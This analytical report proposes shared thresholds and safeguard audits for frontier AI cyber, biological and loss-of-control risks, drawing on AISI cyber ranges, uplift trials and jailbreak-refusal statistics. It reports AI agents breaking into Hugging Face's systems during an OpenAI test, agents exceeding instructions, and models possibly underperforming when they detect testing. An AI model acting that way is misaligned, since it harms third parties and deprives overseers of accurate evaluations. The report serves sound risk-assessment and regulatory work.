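On December 1, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from its hardest simulation so far, which has stronger security controls and no planted route for an attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 and that an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

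The models began with a connection to the network but no login details. Their only instruction was to obtain the administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the research department's systems. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that they formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

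A model that reliably solves Zero Energy would almost certainly complete The Last Ones, which AISI now describes as a small, weakly defended network. The older test therefore no longer separates the best models from one another, though it still separates them from weaker ones. In July 2026, GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model AISI had tested, stalled around step 11.

Zero Energy separated GPT-5.6 Sol from the Astra models, so it is a natural test for a higher threshold. But it has a ceiling too, since two models have already succeeded in every completed run. The two still differ in time and cost, with a median run of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Regulators could use a test for longer if they recorded the cost of a success as well as the success rate. They would also need results for models from more companies, because AISI has so far reported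 only OpenAI models on Zero Energy.

The results probably overstate what the models could do against a well-run company. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders responded to the attack, and one of Windows' main protections for passwords was off for technical reasons. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected machines more easily than AISI intended. However, Zorz notes that a larger budget or a human guide might have improved the models' results.

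Companies and testers also need to agree on what "hardened" means. OpenAI based its Critical rating partly on a trial in which GPT-6 Astra attacked a widely used browser with almost no human guidance. The model had a working attack after 29 hours, but experts found that this version of the browser lacked some of its normal protections. The model needed another 12 hours to break into the official release, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

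The security company Irregular tested the same model on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. The model solved 86, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target. The two findings are compatible if a browser can be hardened without being fully hardened. A common threshold would have to list the protections a target must have, such as current patches, password protection and active defenders.

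Models may also have seen the answers to public tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known browser flaws into attacks, but in one case it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling a different published one. OpenAI then built a version of the test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Secret tests avoid this problem but are harder to share. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that US agencies had until August 1 to set up a classified process for benchmarking frontier models. Foreign regulators cannot easily rely on a score if they are not allowed to see the test.

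### When the trigger should fire

Anterola and colleagues propose several thresholds of rising difficulty, from completing a multi-step attack on a weak network to breaking into hardened targets. The lowest threshold requires extra safeguards once a model's completion rate on The Last Ones is distinguishable from zero, meaning that its Clopper–Pearson lower bound exceeds zero. This bound is the lowest true success rate reasonably consistent with the results, and they use it to avoid relying on one lucky run.

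The bound exceeds zero whenever a model succeeds even once, because a model with a true success rate of zero could never succeed. The rule therefore amounts to "at least one success", however many other attempts fail, and its statistical wording adds no protection against a lucky run.

This also makes the outcome depend on how many times the regulator runs the test. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of triggering the rule in ten runs and about a 63% chance in a hundred runs.

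Comparing the lower bound of the confidence interval with a threshold above zero fixes this problem. The table uses a threshold of 5% and the usual 95% confidence interval.

| Full completions | Lower bound | Original rule | Rule with a 5% bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | Does not fire | Does not fire |
| 1 of 1,000 | 0.0025% | Fires | Does not fire |
| 1 of 10 | 0.25% | Fires | Does not fire |
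| 2 of 10 | 2.5% | Fires | Does not fire |
| 3 of 10 | 6.7% | Fires | Fires |
| 6 of 10 | 26% | Fires | Fires |

Under the repaired rule, Mythos Preview clearly crosses the threshold. GPT-5.5 does not cross it on AISI's first figure, 2 of 10 runs, but does on the later one, 3 of 10. A single run changes the result for GPT-5.5, so ten runs are too few to decide it.

Increasing the number of runs to 30 would help. The trigger would then fire at five successes, and a model with a true success rate of 20% would set it off about 74% of the time, compared with 32% with ten runs. AISI reports that a full run with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85, so 30 runs would cost roughly $2,550. That is very little compared with the cost of developing a frontier model, though newer models may cost more per run.

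Anterola and colleagues avoided a figure such as 5% because somebody would have to defend that choice, whereas the first completions marked a visible change in what models could do. There is also a case for a very low bar, because attackers can try again. At $85 a run, a model that succeeds once in 20 attempts would break into one network for about $1,700 on average, but a real company might notice the 19 failures. A regulator who finds the case for a low bar stronger could adopt "one success in 30 runs", and should then drop the confidence bound because it would only make the rule look more careful than it is.

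A result below the threshold is also weak evidence of safety. If a model fails all ten runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 31%. To rule out a rate of 5% with the same confidence, a regulator would need 72 runs without a success. The regulator could reasonably ask for those 72 runs from a company that wants to use the test to avoid safeguards.

### Estimating the harm

The harm estimate starts from an outside figure of about $500 billion a year for the global cost of cybercrime, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, which Anterola and colleagues treat as a lower bound.

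They divide the $500 billion among ten types of attack and estimate how much more harm each would cause if the public had access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview.

| Type of attack | Attempts a year without AI | Extra attempts | Success rate of extra attempts | Harm per success | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account theft | 80 million | 20% | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
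| Common malware | 20 million | 15% | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 2 million | 15% | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against small firms | 500,000 | 10% | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware against large firms | 50,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Data theft from large firms | 25,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $6 billion |
| Four more sophisticated types | About 3,300 | 2–5% | 0.1–1% | $50 million to $10 billion | $0.25 billion |
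| **Total** | | | | | **$67.9 billion** |

A 10% increase in ransomware attempts against large firms means 5,000 extra attacks. If 60% of these succeed, which is Mythos Preview's success rate on The Last Ones, and each successful attack costs $4 million, the added harm is $12 billion.

To keep the total under $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% (1/67.9) of public access. This limit depends heavily on the estimated annual cost of cybercrime. It is 7.4% if that cost is $100 billion and 0.7% if it is $1 trillion.

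Most of the other inputs are acknowledged guesses. The attempts, success rates and costs for each type were chosen so that the total came to $500 billion. The number of extra attempts was also chosen without data on how AI affects it. The 60% comes from a real test, but the test had no human defenders, and multiplying estimated chances for each stage of a similar attack gives about 8%. Using 8% would reduce the two rows for large firms from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

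Another assumption may make the total too low. The calculation counts only the extra attempts, whereas the full formula also allows for any help the model gives to existing attackers. If all 55,000 ransomware attacks on large firms succeeded 60% of the time, instead of the 50% assumed without AI, the model would add $32 billion in that row instead of $12 billion.

The estimate gives little support to the proposed trigger. The same calculation implies that a model that never completed The Last Ones would still add $49.9 billion a year in harm, about fifty times the $1 billion limit, because most of the harm comes from phishing, fraud and other simple attacks. Anterola and colleagues say that the trigger rests on the change from no completions to some, not on the dollar figures. That is a fair defence, but it means the harm estimate does not yet help regulators decide where to set the threshold,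 as it was intended to.

### Defenders and single disasters

The estimate also leaves out defenders' use of AI. Defenders can use the same ability to find flaws in order to fix them, and 73% of the estimated harm comes from the common attacks against which Anterola and colleagues think AI defences are most mature. If those defences cancelled three-quarters of the added harm from common attacks, the total would fall to about $30.7 billion. If they cancelled all of it, $18.25 billion would remain.

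There is some evidence that frontier models help defenders. In a two-week trial, AISI staff used them to find and fix several real problems in a test version of their own cloud platform. But one organisation's trial doesn't show how many companies would do the same, or how quickly. A hospital could take months to patch a flaw that a model finds in an afternoon. Regulators would need separate estimates of the benefit to defenders with and without the staff to act on what a model finds.

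The comparison with $1 billion is a larger problem. The state laws apply that figure to property damage in a single incident, whereas $67.9 billion is a yearly total that also includes other costs. Anterola and colleagues say they use $1 billion only as a rough reference point, but the difference matters because nearly all the harm in the table comes from incidents far too small to meet the legal definition. Phishing, for example, accounts for 1.9 million extra successful attacks at $10,000 each.

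Only two of the ten types of attack, those on critical infrastructure and on a whole country's systems, cost more than $1 billion on average. The inputs for these two types imply about 0.0026 extra successful attacks a year, or one every 380 years. Other types could occasionally exceed $1 billion, especially attacks through a widely used software supplier, which average $500 million. Even so, a model could cause very large yearly harm and still pose little risk of a "catastrophe" as the law defines it.

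Stronger models could quickly change this answer. Anterola and colleagues assumed that a model like Mythos Preview would give little help with the most sophisticated attacks. If a newer model let the extra attackers succeed 10% of the time, the same rate the paper uses for today's attackers, the two types would produce one extra success about every seven years. This would barely change total yearly harm, adding only about $0.6 billion. Regulators therefore need two limits, one for total yearly harm and one for the chance of a single disaster.

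### What safeguards have to achieve

A threshold is useful only if crossing it leads to adequate safeguards. Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing each measure of danger with a measure of control, so that a company reaching a given level of danger must show a given level of protection. For cyber attack, the measure of danger could be the completion rate on a simulated network, and the measure of control could be the share of exposure that remains after safeguards.

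Anterola and colleagues estimate this share by multiplying the proportion of attackers who can get access, the proportion of the model's ability that those attackers can use, the volume of work they can do, and the proportion of misuse that monitoring misses. They then add leakage, for example through theft of the model.

Suppose that 5% of attackers get past a company's customer checks, refusals and filters leave them 80% of the model's ability, usage limits allow half the normal volume, and monitoring misses 40% of misuse. Multiplying these four figures gives 0.8%. If leakage adds 0.5%, total exposure is 1.3%, under the 1.5% limit. If the checks let through 10% of attackers instead of 5%, exposure rises to 2.1% and the company fails to meet the limit.

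Anterola and colleagues' estimates suggest that harm could depend heavily on how a model is released. They estimate that a model like Mythos Preview would add $135.8 billion a year in harm with downloadable weights, $39.3 billion with public access and safety filters, $0.32 billion with vetted access, and under $0.01 billion with internal use. These estimates rest on the guessed exposure factors, so they are better treated as figures to audit than as evidence that vetted access works.

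OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra does not fit neatly into one of these categories. OpenAI gave the model first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying users and outside developers. It reserved the most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later through a vetted programme called Daybreak Blue. The public can therefore use the model, but the safeguards are meant to block its most dangerous abilities. An auditor would have to check how well the vetted programme keeps attackers out and how easily ordinary users can get around the restrictions.

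**Customer checks** need to be tested with realistic false applications. An auditor could apply using forged documents, stolen identities and front companies, and count how many applications succeed. If 300 independent applications all failed, the auditor could be 95% confident that the true acceptance rate for that kind of applicant was below 1%. The result would not apply to better-resourced attackers. Anterola and colleagues assume that vetting would admit about 1% of low-skilled criminals but nearly all state-backed hackers, who can pose as legitimate customers. The auditor should therefore report a separate rate for each group, and check how often customers resell access or lose control of their accounts.

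**Refusals and monitoring** should be tested by people trying to defeat them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but attackers can rephrase and try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time. OpenAI also uses automated classifiers to detect misuse and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, so the refusal rate alone does not measure exposure. An auditor should stage complete attacks through ordinary accounts and record how many get through, how much they achieve, and how long the company takes to stop them.

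**Weight security** can matter more than the other safeguards because a thief who copies the model avoids all of them. Anterola and colleagues estimate that a model with public weights adds $135.8 billion of harm a year. A 1% yearly chance that someone steals and publishes the weights would add about $1.4 billion in expected harm, more than the whole $1 billion allowance. A thief who kept the model private would probably do less damage. Auditors would need to examine who can copy the weights, how the company stores and encrypts them, and whether a hired team of attackers can steal them.

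Internal use of a model needs safeguards too, although Anterola and colleagues put its exposure close to zero. In 2026, AI agents running a cyber test for OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks. It later encrypted saved copies of Astra, restricted access to them and began monitoring all internal work in which the model used tools, with staff on call to stop it. A regulator that checks safeguards only at a model's release would miss the period when the company tests the model's hacking abilities with those safeguards off.

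## Setting a common threshold and safeguard test for biological misuse

The leading companies describe much the same lower threshold for biological misuse, but nobody has a test that shows when a model has reached it. For cyber attack, regulators have a usable shared test but disagree about where to set the threshold.

### Similar wording, different verdicts

Anthropic's and OpenAI's lower thresholds both concern helping people with basic training create a known chemical or biological threat. Google DeepMind's threshold concerns help for "low to medium resourced actors". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes the published biological thresholds as slight variations on whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat.

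The companies have still reached different conclusions. Anthropic has treated its leading models as over the threshold since Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-5 that August. Both called this a precaution, because neither had firm proof. Google DeepMind found in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its threshold. The published wording doesn't show whether Gemini offered an attacker less help or Google wanted stronger evidence.

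Anthropic itself doubts the wording. Anterola and colleagues report that in April 2026 the company wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed even the lower threshold. The upper threshold concerned weapons far more destructive than COVID-19, and Anthropic accepted that many models already gave the "significant help" it described, if the phrase was read literally. By September the company had narrowed the definition. Under Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a model crosses the upper threshold only if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. If regulators had copied the April wording into law, they would now have a rule that many models break and that Anthropic no longer uses.

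The companies' thresholds also concern larger disasters, those with mass casualties, whereas the Californian and New York definitions start at just over 50 deaths or serious injuries. A common minimum threshold based on the companies' wording would exclude some attacks that the state laws already count as catastrophes.

### What the tests measure

Knowledge tests are the easiest evidence to collect. Models now do so well on long written questions about planning an attack that their scores no longer show which model is more capable. The Virology Capabilities Test, a multiple-choice test with images, still leaves some room for higher scores. Experts averaged 22%, GPT-5.5 scored about 52% in April 2026, and Mythos 5.1 scored 58% in September.

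Scores on this test also depend on the software that runs it. On Anthropic's older version, Claude Opus 5 scored 59% and Mythos 5 scored 56%. On the updated version, Opus 5 scored 55% and Mythos 5 scored 59%. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, which seems right, but with a legal threshold of 57%, only Opus 5 would have exceeded it on the older version and only Mythos 5 on the updated one.

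In troubleshooting tests, a model must work out what went wrong in an experiment and how to fix it, so these tests come closer to laboratory work. Models are approaching the maximum score on one of them, ProtocolQA. Anterola and colleagues found that only OpenAI had used a newer one, TroubleshootingBench. Models already match or exceed experts on some tasks in *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on biological work. None of these results shows whether a beginner could follow a model's advice in a laboratory.

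Researchers can directly study whether a model helps people plan a biological attack by comparing people with and without one. In a 2024 trial by the research organisation RAND, some teams planned an attack using only the internet, while others also had a language model. The viability of their plans did not differ significantly, but the trial used early models and assessed only written plans.

Anthropic's own trials gave higher figures. Participants' protocol scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just under the company's preset warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues point out that Anthropic used small samples and reported no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall may be due to chance. A model that detects that it is being tested may also underperform.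 A result of 1.97 from such a trial therefore gives a regulator no evidence that the true figure is below 2.

In the largest public trial, in the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site gave 153 novices access to a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half had only the internet, and the rest also had leading AI models with the safety filters off. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

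This is less reassuring than it sounds. Hong and colleagues pooled the results across tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes both 1, which would mean no help, and 2, Anthropic's warning signal. If the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 13% chance that the models at least doubled success.

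So few people finished that the trial had little chance of detecting a doubling in the success rate. If 6.6% of people succeed unaided, researchers need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. If 20% succeed unaided, they need about 80 per group, close to the number Active Site had. Regulators who pay for the next trial should choose tasks that a fair number of novices can complete, even if harder tasks look more realistic.

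Trial results also go out of date. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' transcripts and notebooks with colleagues from RAND and SecureBio, a nonprofit that builds biological tests. The original analysis credited 56 people in the AI group with picking the right DNA pieces from a supplied set at one step. Only 12 of them completed the task, so a lack of manual skill looked like the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method, and that the models had often given wrong advice. The success rate was 41% among those 29, compared with 21% among the original 56. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could well find more uplift.

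In expert red-teaming, specialists work through a catastrophic scenario with a model and rate its help. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight that only a world-leading expert could offer. The biologists' median was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave a 4. Two of the three chemists rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. With so few raters, the choice of panel can decide the result. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that the model probably falls short of the upper threshold. But it notes that the ratings may come from fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic disclosed no independent check of the biological risk.

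Anthropic's red-teamers also noticed that users who knew enough to challenge the model caught its errors while others carried them forward, a difference that a benchmark would miss. The same model may therefore help an expert more than a novice, and results for one group can't be assumed to apply to the other.

In a separate exercise relevant to the upper threshold, five teams, each with a biologist and an AI specialist, used the model to plan the defence of a crop against an engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of general biologists from those of plant disease specialists. This suggests that AI can partly make up for missing expertise, although the exercise had only five teams and no comparison group without the model.

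### Why help at one stage may change little

Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages and name the main type of barrier at each. Planning requires information, while the later stages depend on physical materials, hands-on skill, the conditions for delivery, and getting past institutions that screen orders and watch for outbreaks. As with a cyber attack, the attacker has to complete every stage, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances of success at each stage.

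Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of planning well, a 10% chance of getting materials, a 20% chance at each of two stages that need hands-on skill, a 10% chance at delivery and a 50% chance of avoiding detection. Multiplying these invented figures gives an overall chance of success of 1 in 10,000. An AI model that raised the chance of good planning from 50% to 100% would only double the overall chance.

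| Change | Chance of completing every stage | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | None |
| Planning rises from 50% to 100% | 1 in 5,000 | 2 times |
| Three independent routes to materials instead of one | About 1 in 3,700 | 2.7 times |
| Both hands-on stages rise from 20% to 50% | 1 in 1,600 | 6.3 times |
| Every stage improves by 40% | About 1 in 1,300 | 7.5 times |
| Better planning, more routes and better hands-on work together | About 1 in 300 | 34 times |

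The doubling in the second row is more reassuring than the results in the other rows, but it describes a chatbot that only supplies information. Modest help at every stage has a larger total effect than perfect help with planning alone.

An attacker who fails by one route can try another. Anterola and colleagues think this is possible for both materials and delivery, so a calculation that assumes a single route for each will understate the danger. Widely known routes raise the chance of an attack with or without AI, so they add danger but not uplift. A model adds uplift when it helps people find or use a route they would have missed.

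Automation could weaken the barrier of hands-on skill. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes agents that can already choose and operate several specialised biological tools, which may reduce the expertise a user needs. Other researchers have connected AI agents to smart glasses and robots that assist with laboratory work in real time. Nobody has shown that such systems could carry out a complete attack, but they affect the stages that now keep the total risk low.

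The barrier may also have been lower than people assumed. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and other SecureBio scientists, 2026) argues that the simplest path to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. If this is right, both 20% figures are too low. Better planning would still at most double the total, but the total would start higher.

Existing tests mostly cover planning and design, and none directly measures delivery, so regulators have the least warning about the stages where a change would matter most.

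### Estimating without a record of attacks

Regulators can start from data on attempts, successes and losses when they assess the risk of cyber attack, but they have no such data for sophisticated biological attacks. The few historical cases differ widely in attacker, agent and method, and successful modern attacks are so rare that the base rate is effectively zero. If one expert puts the chance of success at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 300, regulators cannot use past events to tell which estimate is closer.

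Companies' own reports are the closest thing to an incident record. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) discusses five cases, published by Anthropic in September, in which scientists used Claude for biological research that raised concern. Such reports help show what misuse might look like, but they can't show how often it succeeds, because nobody knows how many similar users Anthropic missed or whether the work would have led to a weapon.

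The remaining option is structured expert elicitation, in which each expert would estimate a defined kind of attacker's chance of success at every stage, first without AI and then with a particular model, giving a range as well as a best guess. The experts would then compare their reasoning and revise their estimates. A computer would draw thousands of combinations from their ranges and multiply the probabilities across the stages, which gives a spread of possible uplift instead of a single figure. Anterola and colleagues want these panels to include specialists in biological weapons and biodefence, as well as people who can judge what a benchmark score means in practice.

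SaferAI, a nonprofit that models AI risks, has used this approach to build nine models of AI-assisted cyber attack, described in *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. No published exercise for biology covers the whole chain with an estimate for each stage, an explicit baseline and support across the companies.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a known virus. The figure fell to 0.4% if companies also adopted protections against jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. This suggests that safeguards could remove about two-thirds of the risk, but the estimates cover only the overall outcome, so they don't show a regulator which stage the safeguards would protect.

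Anterola and colleagues propose that the eventual floor apply when the simulated uplift at the 90th percentile exceeds an agreed figure, such as 2, and the uplift comes from the stages that depend on materials, hands-on skill or delivery. With a figure of 2, a model would meet the first condition if the experts' combined estimates put the chance that it doubled an attacker's prospects at 10% or more.

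Wide disagreement among experts can trigger this rule even if most of them expect little uplift, which makes it more cautious than it looks. The Active Site trial's main result was no significant difference, but its 13% chance of a doubling would have met the same condition, although the trial measured single tasks instead of a whole attack. Such caution is defensible when the harm could be enormous and irreversible. Regulators should still choose the percentile before they see the estimates, or they will face pressure to pick one that gives a convenient answer.

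They could also check the experts' judgement by asking each panel to predict the results of laboratory trials before publication, then giving more weight to those who predict well. This would test them only on stages that a laboratory can safely study.

The EU is paying for some of the missing work. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), the European Commission's AI Office chose a group led by FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, for a three-year project on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The group will produce risk models, attack scenarios, thresholds and tests, try to break models' safeguards, and shape a standard way of reporting results. SaferAI leads the risk modelling, and SecureBio provides expertise on biological threats.

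SecureBio also won an earlier contract to build biological tests for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as CAISSI was then called (SecureBio, 2026). If one organisation builds tests for both governments, their measurements could match without a treaty. But any blind spot in SecureBio's methods would then affect both governments, so each should have some tests from other sources.

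The EU project runs until about early 2029, and regulators need a rule before then. One option is to presume that a model is over the lower threshold if it beats experts on agreed troubleshooting tests, unless its developer shows otherwise. Strong models already pass such tests, so the presumption would hardly distinguish between them, as Anterola and colleagues would object. But the presumption would create a duty to have safeguards, which Anthropic and OpenAI already accept for their leading models. The remaining dispute would be about whether the safeguards work.

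### Judging the safeguards

Governments have no agreed way to settle that argument either. When Anthropic released Fable to the public in 2026, officials feared that users could get around its safeguards. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* says officials improvised and raised their concerns through informal channels.

In June 2026 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation that is also a subcontractor in the EU project, published *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. The paper makes seven recommendations, shown here with measurements a regulator could use for each.

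| GovAI's recommendation | What a regulator could measure |
|---|---|
| Report results on shared benchmarks, by type of biological risk, including false alarms | Share of harmful requests refused and of harmless requests blocked |
| Report robustness in a standard way | Time and skill needed for a bypass, and how much the model then helps |
| Assess each major way of offering the model | Separate results for public, developer and vetted access |
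| Specify how requirements rise with uplift | Largest share of misuse that may get through at each level |
| Report how new findings change the assessment | Days from the discovery of a bypass to a fix and a new test |
| Give vetted researchers wider access | Waiting times, and errors in accepting or rejecting applicants |
| Add oversight where restrictions are looser | Share of vetted use under review, and misuse that reviewers miss |

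Regulators could start with tests that already exist. *BioTIER* (2026) tests whether models refuse dangerous biological requests. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) sets a minimum standard that requires reasonable, up-to-date protection against a fixed list of easily available jailbreaks, and several frontier models fail it. SecureBio tests models in nearly the form that customers will use, and also requests versions without safety filters. Comparing results from the two versions shows how much the safeguards hold back, and the results without filters show what an attacker would gain by defeating them.

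A refusal score measures only part of a deployment's protection. GovAI's report notes that current tests focus on the model and omit many of the safeguards around it, such as access checks and monitoring after release. It outlines "safeguard levels" that would rate the whole deployment against different kinds of attacker. Under such a system, a company might qualify to offer a model to the public if its safeguards stop novices, but need stricter access controls if the same model could help a skilled team.

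Safeguard requirements could rise with a model's uplift, the factor by which it multiplies attackers' chance of success. Suppose regulators will accept a 5% increase in attackers' average chance of success. At an uplift of 1.5, safeguards can let through up to 10% of attackers, because 10% of a 50% increase is 5%. The limit falls to 5% of attackers at an uplift of 2, 2.5% at 3 and 1% at 6. These limits assume that AI doesn't attract more attackers, and they would have to be tighter if it did.

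Showing that a safeguard meets a lower limit takes more attempts. For 95% confidence, a limit of 10% requires 29 independent attempts that all fail, while a limit of 1% requires about 300, as in the test of customer checks. A serious attempt to extract help with a biological task can take an expert days, so testing would cost more as the model's abilities increase.

Models with downloadable weights would face the strictest limit. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that users can remove the built-in safeguards and that a developer can't recall a model after release. A regulator would have to assume that every attacker gets past the safeguards, so the same rule would allow release only if uplift stayed below 1.05. No current trial could measure uplift that precisely, so regulators would have to decide how much uncertainty to accept.

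### The cost to legitimate research

The main objection to strict safeguards is that they stop scientists from doing useful work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* acknowledges that the same abilities could help a researcher develop a treatment or an attacker develop a weapon, and that the two uses are often difficult to tell apart.

Attackers are also rare, so even a low false-alarm rate can block far more legitimate requests than harmful ones. Suppose a model receives a million biology requests a day and 100 come from attackers. A filter that catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless ones would stop 95 harmful requests and about 20,000 legitimate ones. Cutting false alarms by 85% would reduce the number of legitimate requests blocked to about 3,000. If the change also lowered the catch rate to 90%, five more harmful requests would get through each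 day. A regulator who saw only the share of harmful requests blocked would conclude that the filter had become worse, although the change might be reasonable if answering those five requests gave attackers little uplift.

Anthropic made such a change in August 2026, when it cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). This helps most biologists, but leaves out many who work on vaccines and antidotes. They can apply for Mythos, the same model with looser restrictions, through a programme for vetted life scientists. Anthropic kept this arrangement in version 5.2, released in November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

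Vetting also has weaknesses. A student or a scientist at a small institution may find it harder to prove a legitimate purpose than someone at a famous university. Credentials don't guarantee good intentions either, since the users in the five cases Anthropic reported were scientists. GovAI's last recommendation addresses this by pairing wider access with closer oversight, though researchers with confidential projects may dislike a company reviewing their work.

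The objection is convincing against filters that block whole fields of biology, but weaker against a common standard that counts false alarms along with missed attacks. Regulators could include a maximum false-alarm rate and a deadline for deciding researchers' applications, so that no company could pass the safety test by making its model refuse to discuss biology.

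## Setting a common standard for autonomy and loss of control

The harm formula for cyber attack does not work for loss of control, because there is no attacker whose attempts can be counted. AI agents exceeded their instructions in several incidents during 2026, but these give no base rate for a catastrophe.

The adjustment for release conditions also fails for loss of control. Anterola and colleagues treat internal use as nearly harmless for cyber attack, but a model that acts against instructions can cause harm without an outsider's help, and inside the company it may have access to code, computing power and other models. OpenAI treats unauthorised action by a model as a risk both during internal development and after release.

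### What regulators could measure

Regulators could ask what a model can do unaided, whether it tends to act against instructions, or how far it speeds up AI research. A reassuring answer to one question provides little evidence about the others.

A model's ability to work unaided is the easiest to test. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR, which rates models by the length of task they can complete, put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the top of what its tests can measure. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Regulators could once have used such tests to show that a model was too weak to do much harm by itself, but they can no longer do so for the leading models. The abilities most relevant to AI research are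 also getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

Researchers test a model's tendencies by giving it realistic tasks in which it could deceive the user or exceed its permissions, and counting how often it does so. Even a low rate can matter. If a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day and exceed their permissions in 0.1% of them, they take unauthorised actions a thousand times a day.

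Faster AI research is not itself a harm, but it leaves regulators and defenders less time to respond, and it may produce models that people understand less well. If progress doubles in speed, a test result that would have been useful for a year may be out of date in six months. The speed of AI research is the only one of the three measurements for which Anterola and colleagues propose a common threshold.

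### Five times faster for three months

The three leading companies already have thresholds for AI research, but they word them differently. A model meets OpenAI's threshold if it produces a generational improvement, such as the step from the company's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Anthropic's April 2026 policy sets the threshold at twice the rate of progress the company would expect without significant help from AI, if automation could plausibly explain much of the doubling. Google DeepMind refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and gives no figure.

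Anterola and colleagues reconcile these thresholds by counting extra progress. At Anthropic's threshold, a company moves at twice the normal pace for a year and makes two years' progress, gaining an extra year. At OpenAI's, it moves at five times the normal pace for "several months". If that means three months, the company makes fifteen months' progress and also gains an extra year, so the two thresholds are equal on this measure. Anterola and colleagues choose OpenAI's as the common floor because a company would need more advanced AI to reach it, which makes it the least demanding rule for companies to accept. A company would cross the floor if a model caused AI progress of at least five times the trend rate for at least three months.

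The regulator first has to measure progress. Anterola and colleagues would use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score and can include harder ones as models master the old ones. The regulator then fixes a baseline by fitting a line to the company's past scores, either for 2018 to 2024 or for 2024 alone. This period has to stay the same, because a baseline that included recent progress would rise with it and hide the acceleration. To detect a break from the trend, the regulator compares the company's newest leading model with the latest earlier one that is at least three months older, and calculates

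**(new score − old score) ÷ time between the two models**

The company has crossed the threshold if the result is at least five times the baseline.

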